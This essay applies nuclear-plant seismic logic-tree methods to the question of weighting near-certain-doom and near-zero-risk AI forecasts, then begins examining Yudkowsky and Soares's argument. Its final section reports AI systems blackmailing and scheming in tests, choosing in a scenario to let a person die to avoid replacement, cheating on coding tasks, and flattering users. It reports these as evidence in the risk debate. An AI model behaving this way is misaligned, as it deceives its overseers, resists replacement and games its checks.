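# Near-certain doom and near-zero risk as branches in a logic tree of AI risk

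## What a logic tree is and what earns a theory a branch

Experts disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, which here means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Some put the probability at 95% or more, though often only if somebody builds superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) with present methods. Others put it at 1% or less. Below, "near-certain doom" and "near-zero risk" refer to these two positions, and "endpoint view" refers to either one.

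Anyone who combines competing views of AI risk into one estimate has to decide whether to include near-certain doom and near-zero risk. Excluding them settles much of the dispute in advance, but including them means a few very confident people can change the estimate substantially.

Seismologists ran into this problem in the 1980s. Two large studies of the earthquake danger to nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States relied on expert judgment. The experts disagreed with one another, and the two studies reached different results. The one run at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory led to a dispute over a single outlying model of ground shaking. In the 1990s the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute paid for the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should use experts.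 The latest version of its method is NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

The main tool in these studies is the logic tree, a diagram that splits an uncertain question into successive points of dispute. Each point of dispute is a node, and the rival answers to it are branches. Analysts give each branch a weight, which is its share of their belief, and the weights at each node sum to one.

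### A tree with two nodes

Suppose a power plant stands near one active fault, and its owner wants to know how many times a year, on average, the ground at the site will shake harder than 0.3 g (three-tenths of the acceleration of gravity). This example uses invented numbers to illustrate real disputes.

Seismologists disagree about how often such a fault produces a large earthquake. Some extrapolate from small earthquakes using the Gutenberg-Richter relationship, log N = a − bm, where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or greater and a and b are constants. Each step up in magnitude therefore cuts the number by the same factor. Others think that certain faults produce "characteristic" large earthquakes, which are similar in size, roughly regular in time, and more frequent than that relationship predicts. In a simple example, the Gutenberg-Richter branch gives one large earthquake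 in 1,000 years, the characteristic branch gives four, and the analysts weight the branches 0.6 and 0.4.

They also disagree about how much of the shaking reaches the plant. Under ground-motion model A, which has a weight of 0.7, 10% of large earthquakes shake the site harder than 0.3 g, while under model B, which has a weight of 0.3, 30% do.

Each path through the tree is one complete account of the hazard. Its yearly rate of strong shaking at the site is the yearly rate of large earthquakes times the fraction of them that shake the site that strongly. Its weight is the product of the weights on its branches.

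| Route | Weight | Times a year above 0.3 g |
|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg-Richter, model A | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.0001 |
| Gutenberg-Richter, model B | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.0003 |
| Characteristic, model A | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.0004 |
| Characteristic, model B | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.0012 |

The weighted mean is 0.00035 a year, or about once in 2,800 years. The four routes differ by up to a factor of twelve, and a proper study reports that spread along with the mean. The route at the bottom has 12% of the weight but contributes about 41% of the mean.

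Real trees work the same way but have many more nodes, and NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) points out some traps in them. Because analysts treat the weights as probabilities, the branches at a node should be mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. Branches seldom fully meet either condition. For example, rival ground-motion models often overlap because they draw on some of the same recordings. A branch can also represent a range of values. An analyst who is unsure of the largest possible earthquake on a fault may put 60% of the weight on magnitude 7.0 and 20% each on 6.8 and 7.3, without believing that 6.9 is impossible.

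In its 2012 guidelines, the NRC tells evaluators to focus on choosing which models get a branch, because the mean tends to become fairly insensitive to the exact weights once a node has more than three or four models. This advice bears directly on endpoint views.

### Chance, and not knowing

The example mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Even if model A is correct, nobody can use its 10% to predict which large earthquakes will shake the site hard. NRC calls this aleatory variability, after the Latin word for dice. The 0.7 weight on model A measures how far the analysts trust it over its rival, and better recordings could raise it to 0.9 or lower it to 0.2. Uncertainty about which model is right is called epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge.

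The branches of a logic tree should represent only uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, while chance goes into the calculation inside each branch. Analysts fairly often get this wrong by, for example, putting shallow and deep earthquakes on separate branches, as if only one kind could occur, when the region will have some of each. The line between the two kinds of uncertainty moves, since a better model can explain part of what used to look like chance.

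The distinction matters for AI because two people can both say "50%" for different reasons. One may hold a single theory on which the outcome depends on luck, such as which company builds advanced AI first or whether somebody notices a fault in time. The other may be split evenly between a theory on which catastrophe is almost certain and one on which it is almost impossible. The second person's tree contains only endpoint views, even though her overall estimate is 50%.

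### The standard for seismic studies

The 2018 guidelines are not legally binding, but they are the most developed account of which theories should get a branch. A study that follows them has one goal, to capture "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations." The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits. An interpretation of the data, models and methods is, in effect, technically defensible if the evaluators still find it credible after challenging it and have written down their reasons.

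The work has two phases. During evaluation, a team collects the data, models and methods that the wider technical community has proposed, including the controversial ones, and questions their proponents. During integration, the same team builds the tree and sets the weights. NRC expects that existing models will very rarely be enough, so the team will have to build some of its own.

People in a study have separate roles, and the method relies heavily on that separation. A proponent argues for a particular model and defends it under technical challenge, but takes no part in setting its weight. The evaluators, whom NRC calls the technical integration team, judge all the models impartially, including their own. They can leave out a proponent's view, but they must document why. Peer reviewers follow the project from start to finish and judge whether the team has justified its choices, not whether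 they agree with the resulting model. A person may change roles for a session. NRC reports that evaluators acting as proponents have sometimes exposed the weaknesses of their own models, and in some cases proposed that the team not adopt them.

Most people who argue in print for an extreme estimate of AI risk are proponents in this sense. The process needs proponents, but their confidence in a theory does not set the weight of its branch.

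NRC concedes that "there is no quantitative test to prove" that the team got the range right, and adds that if such a test existed, nobody would need the study. Assurance comes from the team having followed the process and the reviewers agreeing that it did. This is uncomfortable because what counts as "defensible" then depends on who sits on the team, and a team drawn from one school could exclude the other's theories in good faith. The guidelines offer only partial remedies, such as mixed teams, written reasons for exclusion and independent reviewers.

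NRC has since carried the method into other fields. Its *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) includes new technologies with little data or operating experience among the cases where formal expert judgment could help. It describes the 2018 guidelines as superseding the earlier seismic ones, but it words the goal differently, saying that the study should represent the center, body and range of the technical community's views. This change of wording could decide whether endpoint views get a branch. Counting views would admit any position with enough respected adherents, whatever its grounds. A test of defensibility would instead require a good argument, and one adherent would be enough. The defensibility test suits AI better, because several sides have many adherents and the dispute is over the grounds for their views. For problems in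 which analysts must weigh several rival models, the 2024 guidance refers them back to the seismic documents.

### Two warnings that pull in opposite directions

NRC says that if a team hears out a proponent and finds the model indefensible, it must cull the model from the analysis. Giving the model 2% or 5% just so that nobody can accuse the team of ignoring it "should not occur," according to NRC. The written record still includes the excluded model, with its weight of zero and the reasons for excluding it.

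NRC gives three reasons for the rule: courtesy weights corrupt the purpose of evaluation and integration, make the computation needlessly complex, and may lead to unintended and unforeseen results. Unforeseen results are a much more serious concern for AI than computation, since a tree might have a dozen nodes and a laptop could handle it. In the power plant example, suppose the team adds a ground-motion model C, on which every large earthquake shakes the site harder than 0.3 g. Nobody on the team believes it, but they give it a 5% weight to avoid a dispute and scale the other two models down to make room. The mean hazard rises by about 26%, and the owner now has to strengthen the plant because of a model that its own evaluators rejected.

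The objection about purpose is probably the most fundamental of the three. If a 5% weight can mean either that the people who set it think the theory has a 5% chance of being right or that they wanted to avoid a quarrel, readers can't tell what any of the weights mean.

But NRC also warns that distributions tend to be too narrow. People underestimate how much they do not know, and they anchor, fixing on an early number and adjusting it too little. Experts may also consider only published models, which may not cover the range of what could be true.

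Several teams built ground-motion models for western North America from a common database. NRC notes that their predictions agree best around magnitudes 6 and 7, where recordings are plentiful, and diverge at 5 and 8. Every earthquake of magnitude 7.5 or more in the database happened outside the United States, so agreement among the models is weak evidence of how the ground would shake in a very large California earthquake. For its national hazard maps, the U.S. Geological Survey added models with higher and lower predictions where the data were thin.

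The two warnings are compatible. A team should widen its range with models it can defend, including models nobody has published yet, and only with those. It shouldn't leave out an endpoint view just because the view is extreme, since a literature in which most people cluster around a moderate number may be too narrow. It also shouldn't include one just because the view is famous or because leaving it out would cause offense.

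### A theory about one point, and a number for everything

In the earthquake tree, "0.0012 times a year" is the result for someone who accepts two branches, characteristic earthquakes and model B. It is not a branch itself. A colleague who disputes the figure can ask which assumptions led to it and why she accepts them, and they can then argue about faults or recordings.

In the AI debate, people often trade final figures such as "99%" and "0.01%". Each of these is the result of a whole tree. An analyst who puts them on branches has built a tree with a single node, "how likely is catastrophe?", where each branch represents one person's overall estimate. The theories behind the figures can have branches because they address narrower questions, such as whether training gives a system the goals its makers intended or whether people could notice and correct a failure in time.

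Working backward from an estimate of the risk shows what someone must believe to hold it. If catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, a 99% risk means each must have a probability of about 99.7%, given the ones before. If any one of ten independent events would be enough, a 37% probability for each already yields 99%. For a near-zero estimate, two necessary steps at 1% each give 0.01%. The same extreme estimate can therefore rest on extreme claims or fairly modest ones, depending on the structure of the tree, and the estimate alone does not show which.

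Evaluators in a seismic study who know the hazard result may adjust the model toward what they expected. NRC therefore recommends that analysts show early hazard results only as ratios to a base case, so that evaluators can see which disputes matter without learning whether the plant is in danger. Evaluators of AI risk rarely have this protection, because they tend to hear the proponent's number first.

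### Five questions to put to each case

The following questions are this reference's own adaptation of the standard, as the NRC has no such list. They are based on what the NRC requires of proponents and on the biases it tells evaluators to watch for.

1. Does the proponent state a mechanism? A mechanism is a causal account of how present facts lead to the outcome, or prevent it. NRC's list of biases includes overestimating an event because there is a "good story" about it, and a scenario full of names and dates can be gripping without containing any mechanism at all.

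2. Would the mechanism, if right, yield the extreme number, or only a possibility? A fault near a plant shows that an earthquake can happen there, and it takes a rate to turn that into a hazard. In the same way, an argument that a machine could deceive its makers supports a probability above zero and needs a good deal more to reach 95%. An argument that engineers usually fix dangerous faults supports something below 100%, which is a long way from 1%.

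3. Has anyone tested it against the data and against its best rival? In a seismic study, proponents of opposing models present one after the other and answer questions about uncertainties and weak points. If a proponent cannot come, the team's leader should see that someone presents the case anyway, and the leader also has to make sure that nobody judges an interpretation on presentation skills. A victory over a feeble version of the other side does not count.

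4. What observation would lower its weight? Evaluators have to revise their judgments when new data arrive, and NRC names some findings that could reopen a finished study, such as an earthquake larger than anyone anticipated or an active fault that nobody knew about. A theory of AI that fits anything that might happen before the catastrophe can gain nothing from what does happen.

5. Has the proponent defined the outcome and the conditions? Unstated assumptions are another of the biases on NRC's list. Seismologists cannot even compare two ground-motion models until they have converted them to the same magnitude scale and the same measure of distance. With AI, "95% if anyone builds superintelligence" and "1% this century" sound like opposite camps, yet one person can consistently hold both if she thinks superintelligence has only about a 1% chance of arriving this century.

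The answers are not added into a score, and a position can do badly on one question and still earn a place in the tree. A mechanism that supports only a possibility can have a branch, but at a more moderate value than its proponent claims. A number with no mechanism behind it has no place in the tree, however eminent the person who gave it. Whether to drop a defensible branch at the very end of the scale, or clip it by moving its value to a fixed limit, is a later decision that needs separate arguments.

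### Where the comparison with earthquakes is weak

Seismologists can check their models against a record of past events. Instruments cover about a century, historical accounts reach back hundreds or in places thousands of years, and geological traces of old ruptures go back tens of thousands. Researchers can also use boulders that have stood precariously balanced for a very long time. By estimating how long a boulder has stood that way and how much shaking would topple it, they get a rough upper limit on the shaking at that spot over that period. If a hazard estimate exceeds this limit, something in the model is probably wrong.

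Even this record falls far short of proof, because tests can expose a seismic model's faults but cannot validate it. NRC cites a calculation that an observer would need about 12,000 years of recordings at the site to directly measure, to within 20%, the ground motion with a 475-year return period.

Unlike earthquakes, AI catastrophes have no catalogue of past events, and nobody would be left to record an extinction. An evaluator cannot check a final probability of 99% or 0.01% against an observed frequency, so the evaluation depends much more on the arguments than it does in seismology. Forecasts can also change the risk of an AI catastrophe, because AI companies and governments may well act on them, whereas an earthquake forecast does not change how a fault behaves.

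Testing a model's parts does carry over to AI risk. NRC prefers to test the inputs to a hazard model separately where it can, because a mismatch in the final result often doesn't reveal its source. Researchers can do something similar with the nodes of an AI tree by running experiments on whether a trained system pursues aims that its makers did not intend, or on whether overseers catch it when it does. But they run these experiments on systems weaker than the ones in dispute. Seismologists in quiet regions have the same difficulty, since they have to infer the shaking of a great earthquake from recordings of small ones. NRC considers the uncertainty from lack of knowledge inevitably larger in those regions.

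## An outlying high model and a confident low one: precedents from earthquakes and climate

Seismologists and climate scientists have each had to decide what to do with one expert whose answer was far from everyone else's. The seismic expert's model made earthquakes look much more dangerous, and a government working group dropped the model from its calculations. The climate expert was very sure that carbon dioxide would cause very little warming, and the researchers who interviewed him published his answer beside the others.

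### Two studies of the same power plants

The seismic dispute began with two studies in the 1980s that led to the NRC's present standard. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with NRC funding, estimated the hazard at 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covered most of the same sites for a group of electric utilities. Both teams asked many earth scientists where earthquakes start and how often. To estimate how strong the shaking would be, Livermore used models from several experts, while EPRI's analysts picked three models after a workshop and weighted them.

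Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues report in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997) that the two studies' mean hazards differed significantly at most sites, while their medians differed much less. C. Allin Cornell, the engineer whose 1968 work started this kind of analysis, compared the results at about 70 sites. He concluded in *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard* (1991) that the studies roughly agreed on the central estimate but disagreed about the uncertainty around it.

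When an event is rare, disagreement about uncertainty can greatly change the mean estimate of its probability. Estimates of the yearly chance of very strong shaking often differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The low estimates are all close to zero, so the high ones, which have no comparable limit, pull the mean up. Cornell noted that the mean in such cases is commonly as high as the 85th percentile.

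Suppose five experts have equal weights. Four put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 10,000, and the fifth puts it at 1 in 500. The median is 1 in 10,000, but the mean is about 1 in 2,100, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 83% of it. If that expert had said 1 in a million instead, the mean would be only about 20% below the other four experts' estimate.

### Attenuation expert 5

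The real counterpart of that fifth expert appears in the documents only as "attenuation expert 5". Attenuation is the weakening of shaking with distance from an earthquake. Livermore's staff acknowledged in 1987 that his input could dominate the upper percentiles of their results, particularly at sites on rock. The Department of Energy, which needed both studies to design its own nuclear facilities, set out the complaints against his model in its *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992).

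Few instruments had recorded strong shaking in the East, but there were many reports of what people felt and what fell down. Seismologists turn such reports into a number called intensity. Expert 5's model estimated ground motion in the East by combining two relationships. One described how intensity decreases with distance in eastern North America, and the other, from California, linked intensity to the measured strength of the shaking.

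Risk Engineering, a consulting firm, objected to the second relationship. Eastern earthquakes can differ from Californian ones in the frequencies, duration and wave types of their shaking, so the same damage may correspond to a different acceleration. The firm also argued that substituting one fitted relationship into the other biased the result, and recommended deleting expert 5 from hazard calculations.

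Analysts could also compare expert 5's model with measurements. Instruments recorded a 1988 earthquake in the Saguenay region of Quebec at distances where the models made definite predictions. According to the Department of Energy, no single model fitted those records over the whole range from 40 to 200 kilometers, but expert 5's was generally inconsistent with them. In a comparison with a wider set of eastern records, several models fitted reasonably well below about 5 hertz, but the department reported that his did particularly badly at low frequencies.

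These are good reasons to doubt expert 5's model. They concern how the expert built it and how well it predicted, and someone could raise them all without knowing whether it made nuclear plants look safe or dangerous. The Saguenay result is weaker evidence than it first appears because the rival models also failed part of that test.

### One curve in 2,750

At the Savannah River Site, a nuclear weapons complex in South Carolina, a few extreme results accounted for much of the mean. Livermore's estimate for the site came from 2,750 hazard curves, each showing how the yearly chance of shaking falls as the shaking gets stronger. According to a Department of Energy summary, the consulting firm Jack Benjamin and Associates found that the highest curve supplied 13% of the mean and the highest 21 supplied about half.

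On that highest curve, the ground at Savannah River had a 1 in 7.6 chance each year of shaking harder than 0.25 g, which works out to about 13 times a century. The Southeast has had far fewer strong earthquakes than that, so anyone could reject the curve from the historical record. If the 13% refers to that level of shaking, Livermore's mean was about 1 in 2,700 a year, and removing less than 1% of the curves would have roughly halved it.

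Expert 5 was probably not the main cause of this, because Savannah River sits on deep soil, where his model mattered less than it did on rock. Jack Benjamin and Associates traced some of the highest curves to assumptions about how often earthquakes happen, and suspected an error in converting an expert's estimates from an intensity scale to a magnitude scale. The firm also thought that earthquake rates and maximum magnitudes explained most of the gap between Livermore and EPRI. Removing only expert 5's model would have left much of the problem in place.

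### Removing a model and keeping the uncertainty

The Department of Energy's Seismic Working Group met on March 11, 1991 with three investigators who had examined the two studies. It decided that nobody should use the mean curves from either study to set design requirements. The department conceded that this was controversial, but the group had serious doubts about results above roughly the 85th percentile and did not want them to dominate the choice of design.

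In its replacement procedure, an engineer reads the acceleration at the required yearly probability from each study's median curve, using the Livermore curve without expert 5. She takes the geometric average of the two accelerations (the square root of their product) and multiplies it by 1.80, or by 1.65 for the rarest shaking in the procedure, to allow for uncertainty. If Livermore gave 0.12 g and EPRI 0.08 g at a probability of 1 in 1,000 (invented figures), the average would be about 0.098 g and the design value about 0.18 g.

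The group dropped one model but used the multiplier to restore much of the uncertainty, rather than designing as if the medians were right. This is a sensible way to treat an outlier whose model has failed, because that failure does not make the remaining models precise.

The group had considered including expert 5 when calculating the multiplier. The Department of Energy chose the version without him because it came closer to a draft revision of Livermore's results for Savannah River. Agreement between results is a weaker argument than the ones about Californian data and eastern records, partly because the draft contained a changed version of expert 5's model.

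He had altered the model himself, and other Livermore experts had changed their inputs too. Those responsible for earthquake rates had mostly narrowed their ranges, and the ground-motion experts were defining more carefully the random variation they expected around their predictions. Near 0.20 g, the draft mean for Savannah River had fallen by a factor of about eight. The Department of Energy reported that narrower uncertainty about attenuation cut the mean by 30 to 50% in early trials, which would account for a factor of two at most. Since the department judged the change to expert 5's model relatively minor at this site, the rest presumably came mainly from the revised earthquake rates.

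### The committee that declined to pick a winner

For several years nobody could fully explain why the two studies disagreed, so the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up SSHAC early in 1993, with Robert Budnitz as chairman and Cornell among its seven members. Some of the people involved wanted the committee to settle the difference between Livermore and EPRI. The committee decided it could do more good by recommending a better method for future studies, and it did not try to determine which of the old ones was "correct".

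Budnitz and colleagues concluded that differences between hazard studies came more from procedure than from earth science. Experts often did not know whether they were supposed to argue for one model or judge all of them. Interviewers recorded each expert's view separately, and someone else combined the views by formula. For the hardest questions, Budnitz and colleagues wanted the experts to work as a team, evaluating the whole range of positions and then advising on how to represent what the wider technical community believed.

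The committee hoped that, after enough discussion, it would be fair to weight each expert's evaluation equally, but it allowed unequal weights where equal ones would plainly misrepresent the community. The three sponsors said more bluntly in their preface that the process should reduce the weight of an outlying interpretation if it persisted, because a rigid rule of equal weights could let "a single outlier input" determine the whole result.

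The sponsors expected the process to favor interpretations "supported by the data or bulk of scientific thought", which conflates the evidence for a model with how many people support it. Expert 5's model fit the data poorly, which is a reason to reduce its weight regardless of how many people support it.

### The expert who expected almost no warming

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In the mid-1990s M. Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 American climate scientists, asked each for a full probability distribution for climate sensitivity, and published the answers as *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995). One scientist put the sensitivity far below the others' estimates, with a very narrow distribution.

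The published chart includes his distribution with the rest. Morgan (2003), in *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty*, reproduces the chart, which has a separate box and line for each expert and gives the mean and standard deviation of each distribution. A reader can see at once that one man's answer differed from those of most of the field.

He could have had a mechanism for a low figure. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by a little over 1°C if nothing else changed, but warming causes other changes, called feedbacks, that add to it or reduce it. Warmer air, for instance, holds more water vapor, which traps more heat. Clouds can have either effect. Anyone defending a figure well under 1°C has to argue that the feedbacks reduce the warming on balance.

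That is a claim about physics, and it was worth considering in 1995. The narrowness of his distribution is harder to defend. Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues interviewed 14 leading climate scientists for *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (2010), and all of them ranked cloud feedbacks as the largest source of their uncertainty about future temperature. A very low and very confident estimate therefore requires confidence about cloud feedbacks.

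His colleagues may also have been overconfident, since Morgan, like the NRC, warns about distributions that are too narrow. If so, a rule against overconfident experts would have applied to them as well as to the outlier.

Later evidence went heavily against him. By 2020 climate scientists could estimate the sensitivity in three largely separate ways: from the physics of feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. A value below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of them. Together, they gave about a two-thirds chance that the true value lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C.

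His precision made the view easier to refute. A scientist with a broad distribution centered on 1°C could have accommodated some of this evidence by moving toward the upper end, but a very narrow distribution leaves almost no room to do so. If an analyst had given his theory a weight of 1 in 16, or about 6%, and then found evidence that was 20 times as probable on the other scientists' theories, the weight would have fallen to about 0.3%. Evidence can therefore remove nearly all of a theory's influence on the tree without anyone having to exclude it.

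### Keith's case against averaging, and the plant owner's case for it

Morgan and Keith could have averaged the 16 distributions with equal weights. The result would have had a broad hump containing most of the probability and a thin spike near the bottom with about 6% of it. But that 6% would have depended on whom they chose to interview. If they had interviewed 32 scientists and still found only one with such a low estimate, the spike would have shrunk to 3% without any new evidence about clouds.

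In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), Keith argued against averaging judgments that rest on incompatible models of how the climate works. If some experts think feedbacks strengthen warming and others think they weaken it, neither group may have any reason to believe an estimate halfway between theirs. He thought that difficulty in combining experts' judgments should serve as a "warning flag" that the analyst ought to look for a different kind of policy analysis instead of relying on an averaging formula.

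Keith was criticizing studies that run all the way from emissions to a single best policy. Such a study needs one probability distribution for every uncertain quantity, so it has to combine experts' judgments whether or not they can sensibly be combined. Keith thought this amounted to preparing tools for a "benevolent world dictator". Climate policy is decided by governments with different interests, and many of them could learn more from seeing two rival theories and their implications than from a combined estimate.

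The owner of a nuclear plant, by contrast, has to build its walls to one particular strength and cannot build them to 16 different strengths. Clemen and Winkler (1999) say people consult several experts to get as much information as possible, and a combined distribution lets her use all of it. If she refuses to average, the strength she picks will still imply some set of weights that nobody has examined, whereas writing the weights down at least lets others object to them.

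I find it hard to see a real contradiction here, but readers need different things. Someone making a single decision by a deadline needs a combined estimate, while people still arguing about the science need the separate ones. Morgan suggests that analysts who can list the rival models should run each one separately and then combine the results, and that those who cannot judge how probable the models are should at least try to put bounds on the answer. Both approaches keep the separate results. An AI company that must decide by Friday whether to train a model needs one estimate of the risk, whereas a legislature taking evidence can consider the theories separately.

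### Evidence against a model, or dislike of its answer

Critics of expert 5 mixed technical complaints about his model with complaints about its effect on the results. They said that it used Californian data in the wrong place and fitted eastern records badly, but also that it dominated the upper results and made the mean look unrealistic. The Department of Energy used the technical complaints to support its view that the mean was too high. Only the technical complaints justify removing a model. A model's large effect on the answer is a reason to test it early and thoroughly, because an error in it will distort the answer most.

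But people who test only the models that trouble them will find faults only in those. The department can partly answer this charge, because the reviewers also questioned inputs that made the hazard look small. Robin McGuire, one of the investigators, compared EPRI's inputs with past earthquakes and thought some of its teams might have underestimated how often earthquakes occur. The working group also suspected that three ground-motion models were too few to cover the uncertainty. It set aside EPRI's mean along with Livermore's, but it did not delete any particular EPRI team.

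The climate interviews had the opposite weakness, because their privacy shielded unusual opinions from criticism. CCSP (2008), a draft report from the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, lists an advantage of such interviews: they record the range of judgments without the social pressures that can limit discussion of extreme views in a group. Unlike Expert 5, who changed his model after facing criticism, the climate expert did not have to defend his view to the other 15, so the chart shows what he believed but not how well his view would have stood up.

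Morgan and Keith would have had a good reason to leave him out of a combined estimate in 1995 if they had tested his account of the feedbacks and it had failed. Leaving him out because no other expert agreed with him would have been a mistake, even though later evidence went against him, because the same rule would exclude a lone scientist who was right.

Evaluators of AI risk can check their motives by imagining that a model with the same evidence moved the estimate in the opposite direction. Someone who would drop a 99% branch because it rests on an untested analogy should be equally ready to drop a 0.1% branch for the same reason.

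## Yudkowsky and Soares: superintelligence built with present methods kills everyone

The best-known argument for near-certain doom is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They answer many objections in a long online supplement.

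### The claim and its condition

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis that everyone on Earth will die if any company or group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". They use "superintelligence" to mean a system "smarter than humanity collectively", which is a higher bar than beating the best individual humans.

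Yudkowsky and Soares are not worried about any AI that exists today, and they do not predict when superintelligence will arrive. Their thesis could be true and everyone could still live if governments banned its development, or if researchers first came to understand AI far better.

Yudkowsky's number has no such condition. Kraus reports that he told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, puts Yudkowsky's prediction "north of 99%". If Yudkowsky meant the 99.5% literally, he was giving Roose a 0.5% chance of dying from anything else. He would have to be almost certain both that somebody will build superintelligence before a ban or a scientific breakthrough intervenes and that it will kill everyone. If AI can't kill Roose in any other way, each of those probabilities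 has to be at least 99.5%.

The book gives reasons to expect superintelligence eventually. Companies are trying to build it and would profit from it, AI could speed up AI research, and no law of physics limits intelligence to brains. But these reasons give little indication of whether better methods or a ban will come first. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a MIRI researcher's reply to one of the book's critics, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares consider the title thesis "an easy call" but do not think the same about whether humanity will build superintelligence soon.

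The MIRI authors word the claim more weakly elsewhere. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Yudkowsky and Soares, calls extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with present methods. A year after the book, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares called it "the most likely outcome", which could mean a probability of only 51%, and described a risk of at least 10% as a "slightly weaker version" of his view. Of these statements, only the book's thesis and Yudkowsky's personal figures amount to near-certain doom.

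The argument for the thesis has six premises, and they differ a great deal in how well the evidence supports them.

### Engineers train AI systems without designing them

To make a large language model, engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repeating mathematical structure. A training program then processes trillions of words and uses a method called gradient descent to adjust the numbers a little at a time, in whatever direction improves the output. Nobody writes the rules that the finished system follows or can work out from the numbers how it will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow such systems instead of crafting them, and they compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behavior.

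Hardly anyone disputes this. Even *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in Understanding AI that rejects the book's conclusion, agrees that the way engineers train AI will prevent them from making it reliably follow human values.

But not knowing how a system works justifies a wide range of risk estimates, not a high one. Parents can't read their children's DNA either, yet very few children murder their parents. This premise supports near-certainty of doom only if researchers fail to learn how to read and correct these systems in time. Some are trying to learn this in a field called interpretability, which studies what a network's numbers mean. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that researchers could see a problem without being able to fix it. That is true, but seeing it would also give a company or government a reason to stop.

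If interpretability researchers learned to read these systems well, "the present understanding of AI" would no longer describe the situation, so the thesis would stop applying without having been wrong. The phrase "anything remotely like" leaves unclear how much progress that would take.

### Good behavior in training leaves the aim open

The second premise is that training selects a system's behavior without determining what the system is trying to achieve. This assumes that an AI can try to achieve something. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Stockfish, a chess program that protects its pieces, sets traps and wins. They call this "wanting" to win, without attributing feelings to the program. They expect that training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks will produce more of the same persistence.

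The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that whether a machine really wants things affects what it will do, and that much of the book's argument makes sense only if machines become conscious. This seems wrong about chess, since Stockfish beats everyone without being conscious. But Stockfish's narrow aims matter more here than its lack of consciousness. It "wants" only to win the game and does nothing to prevent its owner from closing the program, whereas the argument needs systems whose aims go beyond the task someone gave them.

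The mathematician Timothy Gowers made a similar objection in a conversation with Yudkowsky that he recorded in January 2025. His main argument was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes his arguments from that time as among the first that come to mind, and says they have well-known answers.

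If an AI can have aims, its makers still have to find out what they are. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes an example from the book's supplement, in which people train an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might end up preferring red barns, but it might instead prefer smooth arm movements, bright colors or approving looks from its owner. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, so success in training doesn't show which one the AI has.

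Researchers have seen this happen on a very small scale. They trained a neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes, always putting the cheese near the top right corner. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the network tended to steer past it toward the corner.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favored people who survived and reproduced, but it produced people who like sugar and fat and now buy ice cream and Doritos that do them no good. It also gave peacocks huge tails that make it harder to escape predators. They argue that nobody could have predicted these results from the "goal" of reproduction, and that nobody will be able to predict an AI's preferences from the goals its makers intend.

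Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue against this comparison in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, a company that builds tools for training AI, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but their objection is technical and anyone can check it. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and none of what a person learns in a lifetime. Gradient descent directly adjusts every connection in the network. They argue that a child's upbringing is the closer parallel. If everyone around a child thinks lending money at interest is immoral, the child will very probably think so too.

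This weakens the comparison considerably. Evolution is only one case of a process producing unintended aims, and it was crude and undirected. As Kraus points out, no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and change course. The comparison still shows that such a mismatch can happen. The upbringing parallel also has a gap, because children are born with social instincts that evolved, while an AI has to get everything from its training.

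### What AI systems have done so far

In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behavior as evidence that AI systems already steer in "alien directions":

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed in tests.
- Several models chose to let a person die, in an invented scenario, to avoid being replaced.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok praised Hitler.
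- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots encouraged delusions and suicide in some users.

Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviors are rare and recognizably human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They think the behaviors fit a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives.

They are probably right about the label, but the label matters less than they suggest. The premise concerns whether developers get the aims they intend, and nobody at these companies intended any of the six. But the list does not show a lasting aim that a system pursues across situations, and the later premises require one.

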